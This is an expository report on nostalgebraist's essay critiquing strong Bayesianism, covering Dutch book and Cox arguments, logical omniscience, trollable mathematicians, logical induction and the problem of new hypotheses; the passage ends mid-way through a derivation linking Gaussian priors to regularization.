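# nostalgebraist's "bayes: a kinda-sorta masterpost" and its critique of rationalist Bayesianism

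## What the essay argues against

"bayes: a kinda-sorta masterpost" is a long essay on probability and scientific reasoning that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist posted on Tumblr in June 2017. It is about Bayesian probability, an approach to statistics that treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. nostalgebraist argues against the view, held by some people including prominent writers in the online "rationalist" community around the website LessWrong, that this rule is the standard all good reasoning meets, whether or not the reasoner has heard of it.

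Nostalgebraist also writes fiction online and later became known for posts on the inner workings of language models. Bayes was an older interest, which nostalgebraist called a "pet obsession" and had argued about in Tumblr posts scattered over several years. A masterpost, in Tumblr usage, gathers such posts in one place. *One-Magisterium Bayes* (tristanm, 2017), posted on LessWrong soon afterwards, on 29 June 2017, linked to what appears to be this essay and defended the Bayesian side, arguing that a mere toolbox of methods gives up on reaching objective truth. A LessWrong linkpost (an excerpt with a link to the original) followed in September 2018, and nostalgebraist restated and sharpened several of the essay's points in its comments.

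The essay opens by distinguishing weak Bayesianism, the view that certain mathematical machinery is very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning, from strong Bayesianism, the view that this machinery is the single correct way to do statistics, science and inductive inference in general. On the strong view, Bayes is the "aspirin in willow bark". People used the bark for pain long before anyone isolated its active ingredient, and scientists likewise made discoveries without Bayes because whatever worked in their methods was Bayesian underneath. nostalgebraist calls the strong view "dead wrong" and allows that the weak one may well be true, but wants to explain the tools' power without judging each tool by how Bayesian it is.

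The essay attributes the strong view to the physicist E. T. Jaynes and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose blog posts became LessWrong's founding texts. Their own words support this fairly well. In his posthumous textbook *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (2003) wrote that the rules of probability are "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference" of any kind. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky (2008) called Bayesian probability "the law that governs any tool you use" rather than a toolbox, even for people who cannot calculate the answer.

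Yudkowsky had offered an argument for this a few months earlier, in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*. If a mind starts with no information about some part of its surroundings and later has ten bits of it, the second law of thermodynamics rules out getting that correlation from nothing. In between, the mind must have met evidence and processed at least some of it in the direction that Bayes' theorem prescribes. Any part of a thought process that helps to find the truth therefore "must have at least a little Bayesian structure". The argument is neat, but it uses "Bayesian" in a weak sense. A thermometer also gains information about its surroundings, and nobody would say that it holds a set of hypotheses and assigns them probabilities.

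Several LessWrong readers said that strong Bayesianism was a straw man, and one had never met anybody who wanted to apply Bayesian distributions to every modelling problem. Yudkowsky did not recommend that. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough* he warned that the way of Bayes is much harder to use than ordinary science, and that anyone who knew how to run it over all possible theories of physics would be building an artificial general intelligence. But the essay defines strong Bayesianism as a claim about why successful inference succeeds, which does not require anybody to do the calculation. On that question, nostalgebraist represents the quotations accurately.

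### The machinery

The essay divides Bayesianism into a "synchronic" part, which covers how a reasoner represents beliefs at a single time, and a "diachronic" part, which covers how those beliefs change.

nostalgebraist sums up the representation as "hypothesis space, logical relations, degrees of belief". The hypothesis space is the full set of possibilities to which the reasoner assigns probabilities. Jaynes admits only propositions that have an unambiguous meaning and must be either true or false. "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" qualifies, even if nobody can ever settle it, whereas a judgment that Beethoven's music has the more sustained quality does not. The logical relations say which propositions imply or exclude which others. The degrees of belief, or credences, are numbers from 0 to 1, and they have to obey the axioms of probability: a certain truth gets 1, and when two propositions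 exclude each other, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities.

In *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky compares probability to a fixed amount of clay. Someone predicting whether a light will flash red, blue or green divides the clay among the three colors, and can put more on blue only by taking some from red or green.

The axioms also require probabilities to respect logic. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because B is true whenever A is. Obeying this rule everywhere requires knowing every such implication, which is called logical omniscience. A complete assignment of probabilities also takes a lot of storage, because it covers every combination of true and false propositions. Five propositions allow 32 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion.

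Change comes in through Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, added up over all the hypotheses.

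In Yudkowsky's example, one per cent of the women who come for routine screening have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of the women with cancer and for 10 per cent of those without it. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of these test positive, while 990 do not have cancer and 99 of these test positive too. Of the 107 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, so the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 8/107, about 7.5 per cent. Yudkowsky insists that the rational estimate is 7.5 per cent and not 7.4 or 7.6. He is right given the problem as he sets it, but one reader objected that "We do not live in a maths problem, data can be bad."

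Bayes' theorem follows from the probability axioms and relates probabilities that a person holds at one time, so it does not by itself require anyone to change their mind. Bayesians add a rule for that, called conditionalization, under which someone who learns E and nothing else should take their old P(H | E) as their new probability of H. This rule needs a defence separate from that of the axioms.

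### Three arguments that Bayes is uniquely right

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out the betting argument in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and also 0.6 in no rain. If credences are prices, this person will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1. In general, a person is open to a Dutch book if and only if their credences break the axioms of probability. The argument assumes that a credence is a price at which its owner would buy or sell any bet on offer. It also assumes that exposure to a sure loss is a fault in the beliefs themselves, not just a reason to decline the bets.

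A version of the argument with bets spread over time supports conditionalization. In the screening example, suppose someone accepts all the figures but plans to believe in cancer to degree 0.5 after a positive result. Today they will sell, for 7.5 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the woman has cancer, with the sale cancelled if the test is negative. After a positive result they will buy the ticket back for 50 cents, losing 42.5 cents whether or not the woman is ill. To make the loss certain, a bookmaker also sells them, at their own odds, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the test is positive, for about 2 cents. They then lose 2 cents if the result is negative and about 25 if it is positive. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his blog posts on Bayesianism, counts immunity to such schemes among the traditional virtues of conditionalization, "under the usual idealized conditions". He adds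 that beliefs about one's own place in the world need a different rule.

Cox's theorem, which the physicist R. T. Cox published in 1946, does not rely on betting. Jaynes presents it as the design of a robot that reasons about propositions. He requires the robot to represent degrees of plausibility by real numbers, to change its judgments in the directions common sense expects, and to be consistent. By consistent he means that different routes to a conclusion give the same answer, that the robot ignores no relevant evidence, and that it assigns equal plausibilities when its states of knowledge are equivalent. He derives the sum and product rules of probability, up to a change of scale, from these requirements, and Bayes' theorem follows from the product rule. He argues that any other rules would violate at least one of the requirements.

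The argument depends heavily on the first demand, that real numbers represent plausibility. Jaynes makes the result conditional on it and stresses that he is not claiming that human minds contain such numbers. In the discussion under *One-Magisterium Bayes*, one commenter cited Cox's theorem as identifying the unique extension of logic to degrees of certainty, and another replied that the questionable step was wanting degrees of certainty at all. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a later critique on LessWrong, also points out that the theorem as Cox first stated it does not cover even the roll of a six-sided die, and that the repaired versions usually need unusual extra assumptions.

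The complete class theorems, which go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, are about decisions. They assume a list of possible states of the world, a list of available actions, a loss for each action in each state, and a known probability for each possible observation in each state. A decision rule says which action to take after each observation. One rule dominates another if its average loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Wald showed that, under certain mathematical conditions, every undominated rule is one that a Bayesian with some prior would follow (or, in some cases, a limit of such rules). So if a person departs from Bayes altogether, some other rule would have a lower average loss in at least one state and no higher loss in any.

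*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* rates this by far the best argument a Bayesian has, but lists several limitations. The prior that the theorem supplies need not be anyone's actual belief. An undominated rule need not be good either. A rule that ignores the data and always gives the same estimate is often undominated, because no rival can beat it when that estimate is exactly right. The usual proofs also restrict the set of states and the losses in ways that may not hold in large, open-ended problems.

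### Where the arguments start

These results are sound, but they apply to problems of a certain form, and in each case somebody has put the problem into that form beforehand. The bettor already has a price for every proposition under consideration. Jaynes's robot receives propositions whose true-or-false meanings and logical connections are already specified. Wald's decision-maker has the complete list of states. Yudkowsky also asks, "But when do the theorems apply?" in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, after remarking that the theorems follow inevitably from the axioms.

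nostalgebraist's answer, in the LessWrong comments, is that Bayes is normative for the problems one can actually state in its formalism. This is often a good reason to try to state a problem that way, and nostalgebraist credits Jaynes's book with many examples where the attempt pays off. Sometimes, though, what a person knows does not fit. Then the person must either gather more information, which costs something and may be impossible, or forget part of what they know until the rest fits. A Dutch book argument gives no reason to do either.

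Jaynes concedes much of this. His preface describes an "exploratory phase", in which a problem does not yet have the model, hypothesis space and priors that Bayesian methods need. He writes that almost all scientific problems go through this phase and some never leave it. For these he recommends the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the probability distribution that assumes least beyond the known facts. But that principle also needs a list of possible outcomes, and where there is no such list, Jaynes says only that there is room for new creative thought. He also writes that the Bayesian approach is not universally applicable. He reserves the word "Bayesian" for problems that have a model, hypothesis space and priors, and claims universality for the rules of probability themselves. He and nostalgebraist disagree less about whether there are problems without these than about how much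 of ordinary reasoning involves them. Yudkowsky later replied that a law can hold for people who cannot follow it, but this assumes that the problem has a Bayesian answer.

About half of the essay's headings cover definitions, the comparison with classical statistics and the case for Bayes. The criticism begins in a section titled "Get to the goddamn point already." People know relationships among many hypotheses that they haven't listed, and nostalgebraist argues that a set of probabilities cannot faithfully represent this kind of knowledge. New ideas are another problem, because Bayes' theorem moves probability among hypotheses already in the space and has no step for adding one. The theorem also takes the prior as an input. Yudkowsky denies that this lets people choose any prior they like, and says that a person without an authoritative prior has a new guessing problem, but nostalgebraist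 asks where the guess is supposed to come from.

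## The California example and beliefs that cannot all be listed

Introductions to probability often use a die because its hypothesis space is easy to write down. There are six faces, and every other hypothesis about the roll is a set of faces, so "odd" is {1, 3, 5} and "2 or 5" is {2, 5}. If each face has probability 1/6, you can find the probability of any set by counting its faces. Counting also guarantees that "2 or 5" is at least as probable as "2", so nobody has to check this separately.

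The essay's section on "ignored hypotheses with known relations" starts from this case and argues that people rarely build real hypotheses this way. To treat "Trump will be re-elected in 2020" as a set of die faces, a forecaster would have to write down, in terms of subatomic physics, every possible world in which he wins and every one in which he doesn't. People instead have a few hypotheses they have thought about and a vast number they haven't, many of them related to the first few in ways anybody would recognize.

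One illustration comes from jadagul, another Tumblr user. Let A be "California is a US state in 2100" and B be "the US exists in 2100", so that A implies B. Suppose a person gives A a probability of 98 per cent and, when asked about B a day later, gives the same answer. Each answer sounds reasonable alone, but the gap between P(B) and P(A) is the probability that the US survives without California, so equal answers give that outcome zero probability. The person doesn't believe this, and raises B to 98.5. Then somebody asks about C, "at least one of California, Oregon and Washington is a US state in 2100". A implies C and C implies B, so the answer now has to fall between 98 and 98.5, whatever the person would have said if asked about C first. Many more statements could be placed between A and B in the same way.

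A LessWrong commenter asked why a creature that learns new facts about what follows from what should need its new probabilities to match the old ones or fit neatly between them. nostalgebraist replied that the person in the example learns nothing, because they knew all along that California can't be a US state if there is no US. The question is whether probabilities can represent what the person knows at a single time. The Bayesian framework assumes logical omniscience. People who read "A and B and C" can see at once that it implies "A and C", but they don't keep a table of all such strings in memory.

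### Feelings with limited resolution

Nostalgebraist suggests that people have a "credence generator" instead of the table. They put in a hypothesis and get out a rough sense of how plausible it is. These outputs have an order, so one hypothesis can feel more likely than another, but there may be no fact about how much more likely.

Suppose that A feels "very likely", that B, an unrelated event, feels "pretty likely", and that "A and B" also feels "pretty likely". If "pretty likely" becomes 80 per cent, then

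$$P(B \text{ and not } A) = P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) = 0.8 - 0.8 = 0.$$

The person has ruled out B happening without A. nostalgebraist calls this a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a combination as more probable than one of its parts. Strictly speaking, giving the combination and the part equal probabilities doesn't break the axioms. But it commits the person to a claim they don't believe, and no later evidence could undo it, because conditionalization can never raise a probability of zero.

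The obvious repair is to use more precise numbers. If A is 95 per cent likely, B is 80 per cent likely, and the two are independent, then "A and B" should get 76 per cent and "B without A" should get 4 per cent. nostalgebraist calls such repairs plugging a leak and expects new leaks to keep appearing, because a person knows so many logical facts, each a constraint that the numbers can violate. This is also the reason to doubt that the reported probabilities reflect the person's beliefs "even approximately".

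An error of four percentage points is small, but such errors add up. Suppose a person joins twenty independent events, each 95 per cent likely, to B one at a time. If no addition changes the feeling of "pretty likely", the person ends up assigning zero to "B happens and at least one of the twenty doesn't", which should have a probability of about 51 per cent.

The commenter argued instead that a person's actual beliefs are their betting odds at each moment, "messy as they are", and that plugging leaks is just Bayesian updating, which should converge on the truth for the usual reasons. Most people will name odds if pressed, but the same heuristics produce those odds one question at a time, and odds that conflict with one another do not form a probability distribution. Bayes' theorem requires a distribution to start from, so the commenter supplied one.

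### Treating an implication as evidence

The commenter suggested imagining that the sentences A and B are in sealed envelopes, so that the person does not know how they are connected. The person gives each a probability of 98 per cent and treats them as independent. After opening the envelopes, the person notices that A implies B, deletes the case "A and not B", and rescales the remaining cases so that their probabilities add up to 1.

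| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 96.04% | 97.96% |
| A and not B | 1.96% | 0 |
| B and not A | 1.96% | 2.00% |
| neither | 0.04% | 0.04% |

A is now at 97.96 per cent and B at 99.96 per cent. Applying Bayes' theorem was enough to move the two probabilities apart in the right direction.

nostalgebraist had at first doubted that this was possible, not having seen a treatment of Bayes with probabilities such as P(A | A implies B), but conceded that it was. If "A implies B" just means "not A, or B", it is a statement like any other and a reasoner can be unsure of it. The commenter admitted in turn that the numbers "still look fake", since B moved much further than A, and blamed this on the prior's ignorance. They do look odd. The probability that the US will have ceased to exist by 2100 has dropped from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2,450, and nobody has learned anything about the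 US.

The reply was that the starting prior never described anyone's beliefs. Filling in the table means asking of each case, "do I really believe this?" Nobody can answer that for "A and not B" without noticing that California can't be a state of a country that doesn't exist. Until they notice this, they have "not even filled in" the cells. The independent prior also gives the implication from A to B a definite probability, 98.04 per cent, which is wrong, so the prior isn't neutral about it.

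nostalgebraist then wrote some code to see what happens with longer chains, in which each statement implies the next. Take three statements that each start at 0.7. Of the eight combinations of true and false, the implications leave four: all true (0.343), only the first false (0.147), the first two false (0.063) and all false (0.027). These add up to 0.58. The last statement is false only in the last case, so its probability is now 1 − 0.027/0.58, or 0.95. For n statements that each start at p, with q = 1 − p, the same reasoning gives

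$$P(\text{last statement}) = 1 - \frac{q^n}{p^n + p^{n-1}q + \dots + p\,q^{n-1} + q^n}.$$

At p = 0.7, the probability of the last statement rises to 0.99 with five statements and 0.99988 with ten. At p = 0.5, all n + 1 surviving cases are equally probable and the last statement is true in n of them, so its probability is n/(n + 1). This rises much more slowly (ten statements give 0.91), but it shows that the confidence doesn't depend on an initial hunch in either direction. The California example can supply a chain of almost any length: "California is a state", "California or Oregon is a state", "California, Oregon or Washington is a state", and so on up to "the US exists". The person's final confidence that the US will survive depends on how many of these statements they happened to think of.

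That is absurd, but the independence assumption is at fault, not conditionalization. Suppose the reasoner is instead 90 per cent sure that the ten statements are either all true (with probability 0.7) or all false, and only 10 per cent sure that they are independent. Each statement still starts at 0.7, but after the reasoner learns all nine implications, the probability of the last statement is 0.702. So a Bayesian can avoid the runaway confidence by choosing a better prior. To choose it, though, the reasoner has to suspect beforehand that the statements are connected, and the example uses the envelopes to rule that out.

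The commenter's other defence was that a chain is selectively shown evidence. If an adversary flips a coin ten times and reveals only the heads, anyone who thinks the selection was impartial will come to believe the coin is biased. No method is immune to this. A Bayesian can give some probability to the hypothesis that the evidence is filtered, and over time that hypothesis should become the most probable. Likewise, someone might show the reasoner only statements that lie between A and Z and leave out others that would temper the result.

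Those other statements can temper it. If all statements start out independent with probability 0.5, and the reasoner notices ten that each imply B, the probability of B rises to 1024/1025. If the reasoner then notices ten more that B implies, it falls back to exactly 0.5. But nostalgebraist was not worried about an actual adversary, and even logical facts that arrive fairly can come in clumps, ten of one kind before any of the other. The reasoner's confidence would swing wildly in the meantime.

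### Reasoning without logical omniscience

Philosophers had been working on this difficulty for decades. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that the theory of personal probability should treat as possible whatever a person does not know to be false, instead of whatever is logically possible. Someone who hasn't found a proof of a theorem may then rationally give the theorem a probability below 1. In 1983 Daniel Garber treated "A logically implies B" as a separate statement with its own probability, so that a person could learn it and update on it like any other evidence. This is close to what the LessWrong commenter did with California. But Garber's reasoner still needs a probability for every combination of statements, and his approach adds more statements. Both proposals also deal with logical facts that a person doesn't know, whereas the person in the California example knows the relevant facts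 but cannot apply them all at once.

Abram Demski proved a stronger result about learning logical facts by Bayesian updating in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016). It concerns a mathematician whose beliefs about arithmetic are a probability distribution that a computer could calculate. The distribution respects "and", "or" and "not", and gives no theorem probability zero. The mathematician updates by Bayes' theorem on every proof. Somebody who chooses which proofs to show can push the mathematician's belief in an undecided statement as close to 0 or 1 as they like, without showing a false proof.

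One version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, starts with a theorem t to which the mathematician gives a probability of at most one half, supposing x is true. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise all theorems would get probabilities above one half and all refutable statements below it, and the mathematician's probabilities would give a computable test for separating the two. Logicians have proved that no such test exists. The troll now proves "x implies t", which is true because t is. This rules out the case "x and not t", which held at least half of x's probability, and leaves "not x" untouched, so the odds on x fall by at least half. After ten such proofs, a statement that began at even odds has a probability below one in a thousand. The troll can instead raise the probability of x by proving that various false statements imply it.

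The same mechanism changed the probability of B in the California example, and it isn't entirely unreasonable. Demski's real-life example is the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may well lower someone's confidence in the axiom. But nothing limits how far such updates go. Demski worried less about trolls than about whether mathematicians who work this way are "trolling themselves" by the order in which they look for proofs, and nostalgebraist quoted this worry in reply to the point about filtered evidence.

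The theorem does not imply that every order of proofs is misleading, and Demski found it "concerning but not yet totally damning". Someone at a discussion suggested the same remedy as the LessWrong commenter, to model how the proofs are chosen, but Demski had no good way to do this. A follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), sketched a result suggesting that trolling is fairly easy, which rules out some possible solutions.

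*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) offers a way out with Sam Eisenstat's prior, whose probabilities converge and, in the limit, are consistent with all of logic, so long as the reasoner eventually hears every logical truth. The prior treats the statements the reasoner hears as random draws from a fixed distribution, constrained only to be consistent with one another, so the order of the proofs doesn't matter. nostalgebraist accepted that this works within its limits but found it hard to reconcile with mathematical intuition. Many computer scientists think that P = NP (roughly, that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve) is unlikely because so many ways it could have been true have failed. Under Eisenstat's prior, such failures don't count against it. nostalgebraist also didn't know of any way to apply the prior to practical decisions.

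### Logical induction

*An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) says logical induction is still the "gold standard" for uncertainty about logic, although it is "not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution". Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, introduced logical induction in 2016. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each day, as a theorem-prover slowly lists theorems, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence under consideration. A ticket bought at that price pays 1 if the sentence turns out true. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast (in polynomial time). The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount.

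The requirement is weaker than immunity to Dutch books, which would demand logical omniscience, but it still has many consequences. If A implies B and the market keeps pricing A above B, a trader can keep selling A and buying B, so the market must eventually correct the prices. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) lists several such guarantees. In the limit, every provable sentence gets probability 1, every refutable one gets 0, and no statement is more probable than its consequences. Logical inductors also learn any pattern in theorems that a fast enough program can identify, often long before the theorem-prover proves them. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, they learn to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to any particular digit being a 7.

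All of these guarantees hold eventually, and that was nostalgebraist's main objection in a Tumblr post that Tarn Fletcher shared on a research forum as *Some Criticisms of the Logical Induction Paper*. The criterion concerns whether a trader can exploit the market forever, not how soon the market stops being exploitable. The algorithm that satisfies it works down an infinite list of traders, and on any given day it has reached only finitely many. nostalgebraist pointed out that if it stopped adding traders after some extremely large number, the guarantees would fail but nobody would see any difference in their lifetime. Similarly, trying every fraction in an arbitrary order eventually gets arbitrarily close to the point where a curve crosses zero, as Newton's method does, but only Newton's method is useful in practice.

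One respondent thought this was asking for the wrong thing, since half of theoretical computer science proves results about limits, and the algorithm is meant to show that such guarantees are possible, not to be run. Another argued that there can be no single day after which the market is safe from every trader, because a trader can have any number of hard-to-compute facts built in. One can instead bound how much each trader ever wins. The existing algorithm already does this, and the bound depends on the trader's starting wealth, so one could give simpler traders more wealth to start with.

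A third respondent sided partly with nostalgebraist. One can ordinarily say how long a slow method will take, but no computable rule can determine how long to run this algorithm before its probabilities are accurate to a given precision. Such a rule would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible, and Demski's proof uses the same impossibility. This seems to me the most serious point in the exchange, although a bound on total winnings is more than nostalgebraist originally allowed for.

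In the discussion of the Bayes essay, nostalgebraist wrote that logical inductors don't fix the California problem, but that the existence of the research shows the problem is real: "Either we care about the consequences of lacking logical omniscience, or we don't". A defender of strong Bayesianism would need a result showing that a person with a few rough credences is close enough to the ideal for the optimality theorems to carry over, and nostalgebraist knew of no formalism that provides one. Logical induction guarantees that a reasoner's beliefs will fit together eventually, which is little help with decisions that must be made soon.

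For such decisions, nostalgebraist does recommend a limited use of probabilities. It can be very useful to work out that "this decision isn't worth it unless you think P(A) > 97%" and then ask whether A feels that likely. If a ticket costs $97 and pays $100 when A happens, a Bayesian would calculate the 97% threshold in the same way. But the buyer only has to compare one feeling with one number, once, and the answer doesn't have to be consistent with everything else they might say about A.

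## Mercury's orbit and curve fitting: new hypotheses and the choice of prior

The California example involved hypotheses that a person can already state. The essay then covers "The problem of new ideas", "Where do priors come from?", "It's just regularization, dude" and "Bayesian 'Occam factors'". This report illustrates these topics with the orbit of Mercury and curve fitting, two stock examples that are not taken from the essay.

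In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's closest point to the Sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Later measurements put the excess at about 43 seconds of arc per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers looked for a hidden planet inside Mercury's orbit, suggested that dust near the Sun was pulling on Mercury, and tried changing the rate at which gravity weakens with distance, but none of these ideas held up. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity gives the 43 seconds without any adjustment.

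A Bayesian astronomer in 1890 might divide all probability among the planet, the dust and the changed force law. Each failed search for the planet would move probability to the other two. No observation could move any to general relativity, because it is not on the list. Since the listed probabilities must add up to 1, the least bad hypothesis can end up nearly certain even if it fits the observations terribly.

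Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, show this with a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection in a clean kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a dirty one. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean and one in 3,125 if it is dirty, so an inspector who started at even odds now favours "dirty" by more than three million to one. A sensible inspector would suspect that the test strips were contaminated. That hypothesis makes five positives certain, so if it has the same prior as the others, it beats "dirty" by 3,125 to one. The tiny likelihoods are a good reason to look for another explanation, but they don't identify it. Somebody has to think of the strips, and then the comparison is easy with Bayes' theorem.

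### The catch-all hypothesis

The obvious repair is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Suppose the astronomer gives the planet a prior of 0.5, dust 0.3, the changed force law 0.1 and the catch-all 0.1. Some new observations have a probability of 0.02 if there is a planet, 0.05 if there is dust and 0.1 if the force law is different. (All these numbers are invented.) The posteriors then depend on the likelihood of the observations under the catch-all:

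| Likelihood under the catch-all | Planet | Dust | Force law | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27.8% | 41.7% | 27.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 22.2% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.9 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |

The astronomer has no way to choose a row. The catch-all's likelihood is an average over all the theories it contains, weighted by their probabilities, and nobody can calculate that average without knowing the theories. The astronomer can reliably compare only the listed hypotheses with each other, because dust is one and a half times as probable as the planet in every row.

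The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi also reject this repair in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). They argue that even if one could calculate a catch-all's likelihood, it would generally affect the posterior substantially. They write that for a Bayesian agent, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

### Evidence that came first

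When a new theory does arrive, Bayesians face another difficulty, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists took Mercury's orbit as strong support for general relativity, but they had known about the anomaly for more than fifty years. If the evidence E is already certain, then P(E) = 1 and P(E | H) = 1. Bayes' theorem then gives P(H | E) = P(H), so the evidence cannot raise the probability of the theory H.

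One answer, which follows Garber's treatment of logical learning, is that physicists in 1915 learned that general relativity implies E, rather than learning E itself, and that this raised their confidence in the theory. This is a plausible account of what happened in 1915, but as Wenmackers and Romeijn point out, it assumes that the reasoner already assigns probabilities to the theory and to its relation to the evidence.

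Another answer is to ask what probability the theory would have had if nobody had known about Mercury. Statisticians do something similar whenever they choose a prior after collecting the data and try to ignore the data. This is harder with Einstein's theory, because he had used Mercury's orbit to test an earlier version of it. Without the anomaly, he might have arrived at a different theory.

### Selection without mutation

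Under "The problem of new ideas" the essay has a subsection called "The natural selection analogy". Cosma Shalizi had given an exact version of such an analogy eight years earlier, in a blog post, *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009), and in an appendix to *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). Biologists describe natural selection in a large population by the replicator equation,

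$$\pi_t(\theta) = \pi_{t-1}(\theta)\,\frac{\phi_t(\theta)}{\bar\phi_t}.$$

Here π(θ) is the share of the population that belongs to type θ, φ(θ) is that type's fitness (its average number of offspring), and the bar marks the average fitness of the whole population. If shares are treated as probabilities and fitness as likelihood, the equation is Bayes' theorem. For example, if one type averages three offspring and an equally common type averages one, they will make up 75 and 25 per cent of the next generation. Two equally probable hypotheses with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2 will have the same percentages as their posteriors.

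The equation does not include mutation, so a type with no members never gains any, however fit it would have been. A hypothesis with probability zero likewise stays at zero. Shalizi writes that the equation covers the "selective retention" half of Darwin and Wallace's mechanism and leaves out "blind variation". *Bayes and Darwin* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2022) develops the mathematical equivalence further and discusses its limits. Mutation has a Bayesian counterpart in models where the world can switch between hidden states, but somebody still has to list those states beforehand.

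A defender of Bayes can reasonably say that the theorem was only supposed to judge hypotheses, not invent them, but this gives up the claim that Bayes is the active ingredient in all of science. Yudkowsky's thermodynamic argument implies that evidence must have guided Einstein's guess too, since the guess was far better than a random one. However, that makes the guessing Bayesian only in the weak sense that a thermometer is Bayesian too.

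### Making room for theories nobody has thought of

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose an "open-minded" Bayesianism that keeps the catch-all but gives it no definite prior or likelihood. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, the reasoner separates it from the catch-all, assigns it a prior retroactively and computes its posterior from the old evidence. The ratios between the older hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. This lets the inspector's five positive tests support the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, as they should. The drawback is that every probability becomes conditional on the truth being among the theories currently on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this, and they treat the decision to introduce a new theory as external to their model.

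*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the proposal also loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian will converge on the true hypothesis if it is on the list. The guarantee can fail when false hypotheses are added without end, each designed to fit the data so far. If old evidence counts fully for each new hypothesis, the latest one can always rank first. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by neutralizing the role of old evidence, but explaining that role was much of the original proposal's purpose.

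*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) presents a similar model from economics. It builds the possible states of the world from the actions a person knows about and their possible consequences. Two actions with two possible consequences each give four states, and discovering a third possible consequence for both raises this to nine. Ordinary updating removes states, whereas this model adds them and reduces the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. If the planet and dust hypotheses had probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent and a new theory is given 50 per cent, they fall to 30 and 20.

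The model does not determine how much probability the new theory should get, and Karni and Vierø claim only that it predicts behaviour "at least partially". The proportional rule can also go wrong. Suppose a detective suspects the gardener because a witness recognized him, and the butler for unrelated reasons. On learning that the gardener has an identical twin, the detective should take the twin's probability mainly from the gardener. In a later model, Karni and Vierø (2016) let people anticipate, and so prepare for, discoveries that they cannot yet imagine.

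The most ambitious reply is to put every computable theory on the list from the start. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from the 1960s, does this by giving each computer program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that random bits would spell it out, so shorter programs count for more. Some program calculates the orbits that general relativity predicts, so under this prior the theory had a positive probability long before Einstein. If a computable rule produces a sequence of zeros and ones, the number of errors in predicting it with this prior is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence.

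This answers the objection in principle. But no computer can calculate the prior exactly, so nobody in 1890 could have used Solomonoff's method to find out which program to look at. Program lengths also depend on the choice of universal computer. Switching computers changes the lengths by at most a constant, which makes no difference in the long run, but there is no limit to how large that constant can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if the shortest program for a sequence is more than m bits long, the method isn't guaranteed to make fewer than m mistakes in predicting it.

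### A prior as a penalty

Solomonoff's prior favours short programs, and ordinary statistics also has ways of favouring simple answers. Suppose a statistician fits a line y = wx to some data by choosing the coefficient w that minimizes the squared errors. When the data are noisy, this tends to give values of w that are too extreme. Regularization adds a penalty for large values of w, most commonly a multiple of w².

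A Bayesian gets the same estimate from a prior. Let the noise in each observation be Gaussian, with variance σ², and let the prior for w be Gaussian, centred on zero, with variance τ². Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

$$P(w \mid \text{data}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{w^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The most probable w is the one that makes the total exponent closest to zero. Multiplying the exponent by −2σ² shows that this is the w that minimizes

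$$\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\,w^2.$$

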